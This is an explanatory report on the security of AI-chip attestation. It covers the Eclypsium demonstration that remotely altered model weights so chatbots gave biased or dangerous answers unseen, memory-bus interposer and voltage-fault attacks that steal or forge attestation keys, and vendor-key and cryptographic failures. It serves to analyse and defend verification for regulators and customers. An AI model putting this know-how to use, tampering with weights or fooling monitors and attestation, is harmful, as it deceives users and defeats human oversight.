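On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium published an attack that combined several of these weaknesses. CNN first reported it in Lyngaas's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026). Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, a model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that the change took less than a minute and that users saw no sign of it.

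The attack works only under demanding conditions. According to Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, the attacker first needs access to the management controller or to a data processing unit (DPU), such as NVIDIA's BlueField card, and certain protections must be off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change the host's memory. If the operator relies on the same DPU to watch for intruders, the attacker may also be able to hide the attack.

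Eclypsium calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the files that passed verification and the state that produces the answers. That state includes system prompts and other data in memory as well as weights, according to the company's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026). In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) adds that the host is the easiest target and quotes Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could make a model write insecure code. An operator would notice accuracy falling to 0.1%, as in GPUHammer, but might not notice a small bias on one subject for months.

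Eclypsium has a commercial interest in alarming people about this. It sells protection for AI infrastructure and announced that it had joined NVIDIA's start-up programme (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA was a partner in the research and announced a new security platform around the same time. However, two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible.

NVIDIA's spokesperson responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The demonstration did require these protections to be off. Confidential mode should also help, since a DPU cannot read or usefully change the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that a badly configured server can run an altered model after every file has passed its check, but much weaker evidence that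 a server with confidential mode on can do so.

Attackers may also have easier ways to change a model. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes how researchers persistently altered a model's behaviour through a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw. The attack did not involve the GPU's firmware, so firmware measurements would not have revealed it.

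### Faster discovery and slow updates

AI systems found software flaws much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, and both vendors and attackers can use these systems. This is a particular problem for firmware, which operators update slowly. New GPU firmware takes effect only after a reset, which interrupts the jobs on the machine, and a large data centre will want to test the release first. Firmware that comes with the GPU driver is easier to replace than firmware stored on the board.

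Suppose a vendor discovers a flaw, takes 60 days to release a fix, and data centres take another 90 days to install it. If attackers would need a year to find the same flaw, the fix arrives in time. If AI helps them find it in 30 days, they have 120 days to use it. For the first 30 of those days, the vulnerable firmware is the newest available, so even a verifier that requires the newest firmware accepts it. For the other 90, that verifier can reject the vulnerable firmware, but it then also rejects every honest data centre that has not finished updating.

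That choice gets harder when flaws are discovered more often. If a vendor fixes one serious flaw a year, a customer can insist on the newest firmware fairly easily. If the vendor fixes one a month and a data centre needs 90 days for each update, the data centre will always be about three releases behind. The customer then has to accept firmware with known flaws or find a provider that updates faster.

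AI can also help defenders by finding flaws before the vendor signs a release. This is most valuable for ROM code, because the vendor cannot fix it later. Outsiders can help examine an open design such as Caliptra. NVIDIA's researchers found the 18 flaws in AMI's firmware without its source code, so keeping firmware closed gives only limited protection against attackers.

### What repeated attestation can repair

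Repeating attestation during operation can detect changes that a new report or certificate check would show, such as a GPU restarting with an older release or NVIDIA revoking a certificate. If such a change happens at a random time, the verifier discovers it after half the checking interval on average. That is 12 hours with Fleet Intelligence's default of one check a day, and two and a half minutes with its shortest interval of five minutes. For 100,000 GPUs, the shortest interval requires 28.8 million checks a day instead of 100,000.

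Checking more often does not detect changes that the attestation report leaves out, such as code inserted into running firmware, altered weights or a compromised management controller.

To detect altered weights, software has to hash them again while they are in GPU memory. Doing this occasionally takes little of the GPU's time. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and can read about 3.35 TB a second, so reading all of it takes at least 24 milliseconds, and hashing it takes somewhat longer. A check every few minutes would find a flipped bit or a biased set of weights if the change was still there. The hashing software would have to run where the attacker can't alter it, such as in a confidential virtual machine and on its protected GPU.

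The same method works for a fixed system prompt, but not for the data a model creates while answering a request. That data is different every time, so there is no correct hash to compare it with.

A failed check may also come too late to protect secrets. In the sequence NVIDIA describes, the virtual machine already has the model's decryption key by then. If a later check fails, the model's owner can refuse to send more keys and the hospital can stop sending patient data, but an attacker may already have copied what the machine received.

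## What can an attacker do who has the chip in hand?

The owner of a recent Intel server can use equipment that costs less than $1,000 to extract the key its processor uses to prove it is genuine. The owner can then sign false attestation reports on any computer. None of the attacks described here extracted the equivalent key from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. However, a stolen CPU key is enough to defeat most claims about which program or model a server runs, and other physical attacks do work on GPUs.

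Remote attackers have to work through software and can lose their access at any time. A smuggler, or a state breaking an agreement, owns the chip, has years to work on it and benefits from a false report from it. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) listed the machine's own user among the likely attackers, for example someone who wants to access licensed data that the hardware protects.

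### Listening, disturbing and cutting open

The memory bus is the set of wires between a processor and its memory modules. An attacker can read the signals on it or interfere with them by fitting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its socket.

In a fault attack, the attacker briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage or clock so that the chip makes a mistake, such as misreading a security setting. An attacker can also remove the chip's packaging and examine the circuits and fuses.

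| Method | Equipment | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-bus interposer | $50–$1,000 | Soldering and changing the operating system | Minutes to install, under an hour to get a key |
| Voltage fault | A small circuit board, from about $8 | Electronics and close knowledge of the chip | 1–48 hours per chip once the method is known |
| Reading the silicon | Electron microscope and other laboratory tools | Specialist team | Probably weeks or months |

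The interposer prices come from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025), and the voltage-fault figures come from work on one NVIDIA chip, described below. The last row is only a rough guide, because the effort depends heavily on the chip and little public evidence exists about recent AI accelerators.

### How encrypted memory can leak a key

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory, so an interposer captures only ciphertext. But the encryption on current servers is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees 7F, 2C and 7F written to one address can tell that the first and third writes contain the same data, without decrypting either.

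In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this to steal an Intel attestation key. When the processor signs a report, it looks up entries in a table, and secret numbers determine which ones. The team needed to watch only one signature. They matched the scrambled entries with ones they had already seen, worked out the secret numbers and calculated the key.

Intel's earlier memory encryption for PCs did not have this weakness, but it covered only 512 MB. Servers needed up to 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much, and Intel gave up some protection to cover that much.

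The server designs also lack freshness, the assurance that memory returns the latest value written to it. If a program replaces 500 with 20 but an attacker blocks the write, the processor later reads the old 500. That value still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

### Four interposer attacks

Four attacks published in 2025 and 2026 used these weaknesses. DDR4 is the older generation of server memory and DDR5 the current one. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

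| Attack | Memory | Cost of hardware | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read and changed protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key behind SGX and TDX attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Forged the measurement of a TDX virtual machine |

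WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks, which record signals without altering them. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, built its interposer from second-hand electronics and extracted a key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The same researchers then extended the method to DDR5 memory in TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, which Chuang and colleagues call vastly overestimated. They used tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated logic analysers, which record electrical signals.

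TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Needing kernel control is an obstacle for a technician who has slipped into someone else's data centre, but not for the server's owner.

The team extracted keys from Intel machines that had the status "UpToDate", so a verifier that required the newest firmware would still have accepted those machines. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. A feature AMD had added hides the encrypted memory from the host's software but not from someone reading the signals on the wires.

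Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with memory instead. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gives the attacker access to protected data. Intel and AMD had released software fixes after an earlier attack by the same team in 2024, but KU Leuven explains that the hardware was still vulnerable. The fixes checked for duplicate addresses only when the machine started, and Battering RAM's interposer evaded that check.

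DDR5 makes this trick impractical, so De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) found another in *DDRop*. Their interposer drops chosen memory writes, so the processor keeps using old data. They started their own virtual machine with software of their choice, then overwrote its recorded measurement with that of a trusted virtual machine. The processor signed a valid report containing the false measurement. This worked even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode. In the default mode, they could also read another customer's virtual machine and then restore its original data, leaving its attestation status unchanged.

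The WireTap researchers had suggested faster memory buses as a defence, SecurityWeek reported, because their second-hand equipment could not keep up unless they slowed the bus down. DDRop also weakens that defence, because its interposer runs at full DDR5 speed. The interposer's parts cost $159. That figure excludes research and assembly, but later attackers can skip most of the research because the team has published the designs.

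An owner may not need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracted the secret from which each processor derives its attestation keys. A firmware update doesn't help, because someone with that secret can also calculate the new version's key.

### Out of scope

Neither Intel nor AMD promised to stop these attacks. In response to TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it cannot change current processors' memory encryption with an update. The attack should therefore work as long as verifiers accept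 those processors.

As Gu and colleagues describe it, NVIDIA's threat model for confidential GPUs includes someone who taps the connection between CPU and GPU or pulls the GPU out of the server. It excludes someone who opens the chip's package to probe the wiring or memory inside. NVIDIA's confidential mode also depends on an Intel or AMD processor, so a customer is exposed to any attack that those companies exclude from their own threat models.

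These exclusions are defensible for a cloud customer, because the data centre has guards and cameras, and a large provider caught tapping its customers' memory would lose a great deal of business. A regulator can't rely on these safeguards if the data centre's operator is the suspect.

Some blockchain networks are already in the regulator's position, because they accept strangers' machines that pass attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator in BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks on the Ethereum blockchain, could steal secrets and trade ahead of other users undetected. All the validating machines in the Secret network, which has a market value of $57 million, share one master key, so the team only had to break into one machine to expose the whole network's private data. An arms-control system that gave every chip the same secret would have the same weakness.

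### What a stolen CPU key does to GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation without stealing a GPU's key. They used the stolen Intel key to forge the CPU's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers inside TDX, accepted this evidence even though their workloads ran without protection.

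In the hospital example, the provider's ordinary server would pass the hospital's nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere, which would sign an accurate report about itself. The forged CPU report would describe a confidential virtual machine that does not exist, and the hospital would send patient data to a server whose owner can read it.

Nothing proved that the GPU in the report was the one serving this virtual machine. Placing a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's report, as described earlier, no longer proves this once an attacker has the CPU's key, because the attacker can forge a CPU report containing any hash.

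A GPU could instead sign the identity of the virtual machine with which it shares encryption keys, which would stop an attacker from using a report from an unrelated GPU. But an owner with a genuine GPU and a stolen CPU key could still pass this check by connecting the GPU to a forged confidential virtual machine, because the GPU cannot independently distinguish it from a real one.

Even the simpler task of tying a report to a network connection has proved difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven methods. With all seven, an attacker could get a client to check a legitimate server and then send its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

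Stealing a CPU's key and stealing a GPU's key have different consequences:

| Claim | With a stolen CPU key | With a stolen GPU key |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs the promised program and model | Owner can forge it | Still rests on the CPU's report |
| Nobody else can read the customer's data | Owner can forge it | Owner can impersonate the GPU and read what it receives |
| The GPU runs genuine, current firmware | Unaffected | Owner can forge it |
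| The GPU is near a landmark server | Unaffected | Owner can forge it |
| The GPU is still in the provider's fleet | Unaffected | Owner can forge it |

The interposer attacks are therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to verify how an AI model was trained or which model answers a prompt. They matter much less for export checks, which need only the GPU's own signature. Fleet Intelligence already attests GPUs outside confidential mode, without a CPU report.

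### Memory inside the package

An H100's memory sits in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker has no socket in which to fit an interposer. Gu and colleagues consider opening the package difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because modern GPUs have many layers of dense wiring. An attacker who did reach the memory wires would find the data unencrypted. The device identity key should be harder to reach, because it is stored in fuses that apparently only one engine can read.

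The package does not protect the CPU's memory modules, which hold the driver's keys for traffic to the GPU. An attacker who reads those keys can decrypt the traffic without touching the GPU. The published interposer attacks target Intel and AMD processors, so they do not show whether NVIDIA's Vera processors have the same weakness.

Voltage attacks can work on a GPU whose memory is in the package. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, November 2026) describes one on the GA100, the Ampere-generation chip in NVIDIA's A100. NVIDIA also used the GA100 in the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card, and used fuses to switch off many of its features. By disturbing the voltage as the card starts, Kate could program fuses that NVIDIA had locked.

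Nobody can change a fuse back, so a safe design should make each change more restrictive. On the GA100, changing some fuses grants more access. Kate's card went from 8 GB of usable memory to 80 GB and ran one arithmetic test about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100.

Kate describes changing fuses in the GA100, not reading a secret from them, and that chip predates NVIDIA's confidential mode. But later NVIDIA GPUs keep their identity keys in fuses, and the attack on AMD's Milan processors got its secret through flaws in the circuit that controls access to the fuses. Voltage faults have also yielded attestation keys from three generations of AMD processors. Kate's method could therefore plausibly expose a GPU's key. No public evidence cited here shows whether Hopper or Blackwell resists it. Kate informed NVIDIA before publishing, and the company is in the best position to know.

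### Breaking one chip or a whole product line

Kate's method applies to every GA100, but each card needs its own wiring and its own search for the right moment. *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the search takes 1 to 48 hours and that bad settings can disrupt the chip. Of the ten 8 GB cards Kate examined, nine had 80 GB of working memory and one had 64 GB.

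A software attack on the same card scales far better. In a September 2026 talk, Krohn explained how guessing a test encryption key had made it possible to read NVIDIA's start-up code and find a bug in it (*FACEB13D exploit*, 2026). The exploit unlocked 64 GB. Every card of that type accepts the same vulnerable code, so once someone has written the exploit, unlocking each additional card takes almost no effort.

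The mining card also gives real prices for a physical attack. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* puts the price of an A100 with 80 GB at $20,000, and Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, gives the cost of the hack. The technician's wage is an assumption:

| | Fastest search | Slowest search |
|---|---|---|
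| Mining card | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Parts | $8 | $8 |
| Technician at $50 an hour | $50 | $2,400 |
| **Total** | **$2,558** | **$4,908** |
| Price of an A100 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Possible gain** | **$17,442** | **$15,092** |

Even with the slowest search, the owner could destroy three in four cards and still break even. The real gain would be smaller, because a buyer would presumably pay less for a modified card without a warranty. But the search can run unattended, so counting 48 hours of wages overstates the labor cost.

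If someone found a way to copy a GPU's identity key for the same $2,408 in parts and labour, a smuggler could ship the GPU abroad and leave behind an ordinary PC that uses the copied key to answer location checks. At $30,000 per GPU, the price Baker and colleagues used to estimate replacement costs, the attack would add only about 8% to what the forbidden buyer pays. Copying the keys of 1,000 GPUs would cost about $2.4 million, and 20 workbenches running day and night could do it in at most 100 days.

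An attack that costs a few thousand dollars per chip would slow a smuggler down but would not make smuggling unprofitable. Smuggling would become unprofitable only if copying each key cost nearly as much as the premium a banned buyer would pay over the normal price.

Whether the chip survives the attack also matters. Each GPU has its own key, so a smuggler who destroys a GPU to read its key can sign reports as that GPU but can no longer sell it. Reading the silicon is therefore a poor method for smuggling, however cheap it becomes. It is more useful to an owner who wants to deceive customers or treaty inspectors about a workload, because the key from one destroyed GPU can sign any number of false reports. Reading the silicon could also reveal a secret that all chips of that model share.

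### Seals, better keys and inspections

Two proposals could better protect the memory bus on future processors, but neither helps servers already in use. Chuang and colleagues want encryption that never produces the same result twice, even for the same data, though they say it needs more research at server scale. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules with their own keys and certificates. The processor and each module would agree on a shared key at start-up and then authenticate the traffic between them, which should expose a missing write. An observer could still see the type and timing of commands.

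Some blockchain networks have responded to TEE.fail by accepting only processors in places they trust. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to tie confidential virtual machines to a known data centre. This makes sense for a customer who trusts a large cloud provider and worries about impostors, but it doesn't help a regulator who distrusts the data centre's owner.

A regulator can put a tamper-evident seal on the server to show whether someone has opened the case, though the seal doesn't prevent an attack. Without a seal, an owner could fit an interposer, steal the key within an hour, and have an ordinary-looking server again by the next day. The attestation report wouldn't reveal the theft, but an inspector who arrived six months later would still see a broken seal.

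The seal has to be hard to copy, and the inspector needs a record of how it looked when new. The seal also has to cover every part the claim depends on, so a seal on the GPU alone would not have revealed any of the four interposer attacks. The main practical difficulty is repairs. Memory modules and GPUs fail, and a technician who replaces one has to break the seal, which gives a dishonest owner an excuse for a broken seal.

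A stronger enclosure erases the key when someone opens it, as in the design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The attacker then can't copy the key, and the regulator doesn't have to wait for an inspection. But the sensors that detect the opening need power even during shipping, and if they were triggered by accident, an honest owner would have a GPU that can no longer identify itself.

Chip makers can also avoid storing the key by using a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The chip recreates the key each time it starts, so someone who cuts open an unpowered chip finds no stored key, and the cutting may disturb the differences needed to recreate it. But the key still exists while the chip is using it, so this approach gives little protection against voltage faults and would not have stopped TEE.fail, which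 relied on observing a key in use.

Some chips are also getting protection on the back of the silicon, where attackers can reach the circuits without going through the wiring on the front. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is adding this protection, apparently to its Versal programmable chips rather than its Instinct GPUs.

If the vendor learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke that key's certificate. Revocation works well against a per-chip attack because it affects only one GPU. The vendor might suspect a theft if the same key is used in two places at once, but a careful smuggler would avoid this by never using the original GPU's key after shipping the GPU. Revocation works badly when an attack breaks a whole product line, because the vendor would have to either revoke the keys of every GPU of that model, including those of honest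 owners, or leave the forgers' keys valid.

Revocation also doesn't address DDRop, because the attacker doesn't steal a key but gets the processor itself to sign the false measurement. This attack requires the interposer to be in the server while the attacker makes the forgery, so an unannounced inspection might find it.

An on-site inspector can check things that no signature covers. The inspector can count the GPUs, compare the seals with the earlier record and look for extra hardware around the memory. To catch a PC that is answering with a copied key, the inspector can disconnect the server from the network, then have it sign a new nonce and complete a computation that only a GPU of the right model could finish in time. The inspector can also take a few GPUs to a laboratory to look for signs of soldering or opened packages. The inspector should choose them, because a dishonest owner would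 hand over GPUs that nobody had tampered with.

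## What if the vendor, its keys or its cryptography cannot be trusted?

Someone who stole the key NVIDIA uses to certify its GPUs could make an ordinary computer pass attestation as any number of GPUs, including ones NVIDIA never made. An owner with soldering equipment usually has to attack chips one at a time, but a failure at the vendor can affect every chip of a model at once, and attestation reports may show no sign of it.

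### What every check takes from the vendor

A customer can run the checks on its own machines, but most of what it checks against still comes from the vendor:

| The vendor supplies | What one failure could allow | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits and ROM code | Attackers run code before any check, or every chip has a hidden function | Make new chips |
| Identity keys from the factory | Someone with copies impersonates those GPUs | Revoke and replace those GPUs |
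| Certificate-signing keys | Someone invents GPUs | Issue new certificates to all genuine GPUs |
| Firmware-signing key | Malicious firmware starts | Block the key, if the chip can do so |
| Reference values | Verifiers accept malicious firmware | Correct the values |
| Verification and status services | False passes, or stolen keys that still look valid | Use another verifier, correct the status data |

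Some of these failures are much worse than others. Suppose a thief copies only NVIDIA's firmware-signing key and installs altered firmware on the hospital's rented GPU. The firmware starts, but its measurement matches no reference file, so the hospital's verifier rejects it. This check works as long as unaltered code takes the measurement. To get past the verifier, the thief would also need the key that signs the reference files.

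A thief with the key that signs device certificates can forge a GPU's attestation report without having a GPU. The thief creates a key pair on a PC, certifies it as a GPU's identity, and uses it to sign a report that lists NVIDIA's published measurements, and every signature is valid. NVIDIA's status service might have no record of an invented certificate, but the status protocol identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, not by the key inside it, so the thief can reuse the serial number of a genuine GPU's certificate and get the answer "good".

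Vendors typically keep their signing keys in dedicated hardware and require several employees to approve each use. These measures protect against thieves and rogue employees, but not against a government that orders the company to sign something.

### When boot code and signing keys failed

The best-documented failures affected the kinds of component that data-centre GPUs also use, though none involved a data-centre GPU. Whether the vendor could repair them depended mainly on where the faulty part was stored.

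In April 2018, Katherine Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of the Tegra X1, an NVIDIA processor best known from the Nintendo Switch games console. In recovery mode, the ROM accepts commands over USB. When it received a request for the device's status, it copied as many bytes as the request specified, up to 65,535, without checking whether they fitted. The excess overwrote the address the program would return to, so the ROM jumped to the attacker's code without checking its signature.

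An attacker needed the Switch and a cable to exploit the flaw. NVIDIA could correct the ROM's behaviour on new chips by burning small patches into fuses at the factory, but not on chips already sold. Nintendo had sold about 17.8 million Switches by the end of March 2018. Nintendo could still ban modified consoles from its online service, much as a relying party can stop accepting a GPU. A similar flaw in a GPU with an identity key might also expose the key, because the start-up code handles the fused secret. This risk is not purely theoretical, because Krohn found a bug in the start-up code of NVIDIA's mining card.

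The damage from a leaked signing key is just as hard to repair if the matching public key is fixed in hardware. With Intel's Boot Guard, a PC's processor checks the first firmware against the computer maker's key, and the maker burns a hash of that key into fuses. In spring 2023, extortionists published data they had stolen from MSI, which makes PCs and motherboards. The firmware-security company Binarly found that the data included firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Neither MSI nor Intel can change the fuses in those machines. MSI advised customers to download firmware only from its website, but that doesn't stop an intruder who can already write to a machine's flash memory.

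In July 2024, Binarly disclosed PKfail, which affected hundreds of computer models from makers including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. The makers had shipped machines with test keys from the firmware supplier AMI, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Someone had posted the private half of one such key in a public code repository, in a file with a four-character password. An attacker with that key and administrator rights could approve malicious start-up software. The oldest affected firmware dated from 2012. The key is in flash memory, so a firmware update can replace it, but each owner has to install the update.

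AMD's failure was in the signature check itself. Microcode is the lowest-level code in a processor, and AMD's processors accept a microcode patch only if AMD has signed it. The signature covers a hash of the patch rather than the whole patch, and AMD computed that hash with a function called AES-CMAC. AES-CMAC is safe only while its key is secret, but AMD had used an example key from a public NIST document. Google researchers, who disclosed the flaw in February 2025, could therefore write their own patches that passed the check. They demonstrated this with a patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4.

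The attack threatened the isolation of AMD's confidential virtual machines, but it required administrator rights on the host, which a cloud provider has. AMD issued an update that replaced the weak function. It also updated its security firmware so that customers could check attestation reports for the fix and refuse machines without it. Attestation was useful here because AMD could replace the faulty code and customers could still trust the part that signed the reports.

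### The H20 and the backdoor dispute

All these failures were accidents. A backdoor is a deliberate, hidden way around a system's controls, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. NVIDIA designed the H20, a Hopper GPU, for Chinese data centres. After the United States lifted its export restrictions on the chip, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. The regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*.

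The regulator's July 2025 announcement cited American AI experts who had said that technology for tracking chips and shutting them down was mature. The technology's maturity is weak evidence that the H20 contains it, and the regulator published no technical analysis.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August with the post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denies that any NVIDIA chip contains these features and argues that none should, because attackers would eventually find and use them. He makes an exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as a phone's remote-wipe function.

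Outsiders can't confirm the denial through attestation, because if NVIDIA had hidden a function in its signed firmware, the measurement would still match NVIDIA's own reference value. Gu and colleagues could still read some registers, most of them undocumented, on an H100 in confidential mode. This is not evidence of a backdoor, but it illustrates how much of the chip an outsider has to take on trust.

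NVIDIA could also add a restriction later, even if its chips contain none today. Its key determines which firmware a GPU will start, so it could sign a release that does not work in certain countries. This would be much weaker than a remote switch, because owners could keep using their GPUs with the older firmware. But an owner who needed the new release to fix a serious flaw would find it harder to refuse.

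The exception for optional software has become harder to apply since NVIDIA announced that many foreign cloud companies will have to use Fleet Intelligence. These companies can still remove the software, and it can't switch off a GPU, so it still isn't much like what most people mean by a backdoor.

### Does mandatory tracking create a new weakness?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, argues that the Chip Security Act would make American chips less secure. The same chips go to governments, hospitals and the military in the United States and allied countries. An enemy who found a flaw in the location mechanism might use it to locate or disable those chips. Older chips could keep such flaws for years after designers fixed them in newer models.

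The CAIS Action Fund replies that a signed ping does not let anyone access a chip's data or slow or stop the chip. It defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented system access", whereas it says the location software would be open and under the owner's control. It adds that the check would use the same authenticated channels as existing attestation.

The reply is correct that a ping is meant only to exchange a nonce and an answer, with no command to stop working. But a bug could still give an attacker more access than the designers intended. The Tegra X1's USB command was only meant to return the device's status, but it gave attackers control of the chip because the code mishandled a length. The fast version of the ping, in which the chip's firmware computes the answer, would add new code that handles network messages.

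Designers can keep that risk small by giving the message a fixed length of 32 bytes, so that it contains no length field to abuse, and by running the code without access to the memory that holds customers' data. GPUs already answer attestation requests with a similar exchange, so a carefully written ping would add modest risk. The landmark servers' records are another target, because they would show where thousands of GPUs are. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports the Act, argues that a check through the hardware root of trust need not send any additional data. But a signed reply identifies a particular GPU, and its timing reveals roughly where that GPU is, so the records are sensitive even if they contain nothing else.

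The Center's warning about kill switches is weaker. It says manufacturers would "in effect" install one, but the Senate text it cites only directed two departments to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The later House text neither requires nor forbids a kill switch.

Both NVIDIA and the Center cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed this encryption chip in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Each message carried an access field that investigators could use to recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip validated this field with only a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, after about 65,536 attempts on average, and then send encrypted messages the government could not read.

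This flaw let users evade the government's access. It did not help outsiders read anyone's messages, although the Center says it "allowed unauthorized access". It is therefore better evidence that owners will find ways to cheat a mandatory mechanism than that enemies will take it over. Also, unlike a ping, Clipper was built to expose private communications.

### Signature algorithms that a chip cannot replace

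Even if a vendor is honest and guards its keys well, anyone who can calculate a private key from its public key can forge signatures without stealing anything or touching a chip. The vendor's certificate-signing key would be the best target, because calculating it once would let the attacker issue certificates for any number of nonexistent chips.

Current roots of trust mostly use two older signature families, RSA and ECDSA. RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and ECDSA's on the difficulty of a problem about points on an elliptic curve. The number in a curve's name is its size in bits, so P-384 is larger than P-256 and normally much harder to attack.

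| Device | Signature on attestation reports |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | ECDSA with P-384 |
| AMD processors with SEV-SNP | ECDSA with P-384 |
| Intel processors with SGX or TDX | ECDSA with P-256 |
| Chips with Caliptra 2.0 or later | ECDSA with P-384, and ML-DSA |

Of the algorithms in the table, only ML-DSA is designed to resist a large quantum computer, which could break RSA and ECDSA at any key size in practical use. For checking firmware, designers can also use signatures that depend only on hash functions, such as LMS, which Caliptra supports, and SLH-DSA, which OpenTitan supports. An LMS key can safely sign only a limited number of messages, which is acceptable for a vendor that releases firmware a few times a year but not for a GPU that signs reports every day. SPDM, the protocol that carries requests to the GPU, gained post-quantum options in version 1.4 in 2025.

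The new signatures are large. A public key and a signature together take 7,219 bytes with the strongest version of ML-DSA, compared with about 192 for P-384. In a chain of five certificates, the keys and signatures take about 36,000 bytes instead of 960, which is a lot for a security processor with little memory.

Verifiers can adopt new algorithms through ordinary software updates, but an older GPU's ROM will always check the first firmware in the way its designers chose. That doesn't make the GPU useless. Its fused secret is only a random number, and updated firmware could use a value derived from it to create an ML-DSA key pair. The vendor would have to certify the new key before attackers could forge the old signatures, because the chip has only its old key with which to vouch for the new one. The vendor could do this in three steps:

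1. Each GPU creates an ML-DSA key pair and signs the new public key with its old identity key.
2. The vendor checks the old signature while the old algorithm is still secure.
3. The vendor issues a certificate for the new key and signs it with a post-quantum method.

A GPU in a warehouse or on a disconnected network could miss the deadline. Secure boot would also remain weak, because an attacker who could forge the old firmware signature could still get malicious firmware past the ROM. But if the ROM mixes the firmware's measurement into the chip's keys, the malicious firmware would get a different ML-DSA key that the vendor had never certified, so attestation could remain reliable even if secure boot failed.

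### The December 2026 disclosures

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had independently discovered "weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing its own unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed as long as the algorithms have. According to the statement, they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies do not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier.

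The public therefore does not know whether the findings affect any signature that an AI accelerator uses. Three days earlier, the NSA and two other US agencies had also confirmed that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in use, again without saying which. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST did not name the affected cryptography either.

Outsiders have looked for clues in guidance that the NSA published at the same time. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes a passage that tells operators to check for several algorithms, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He considers RSA and P-384 a stopgap at best.

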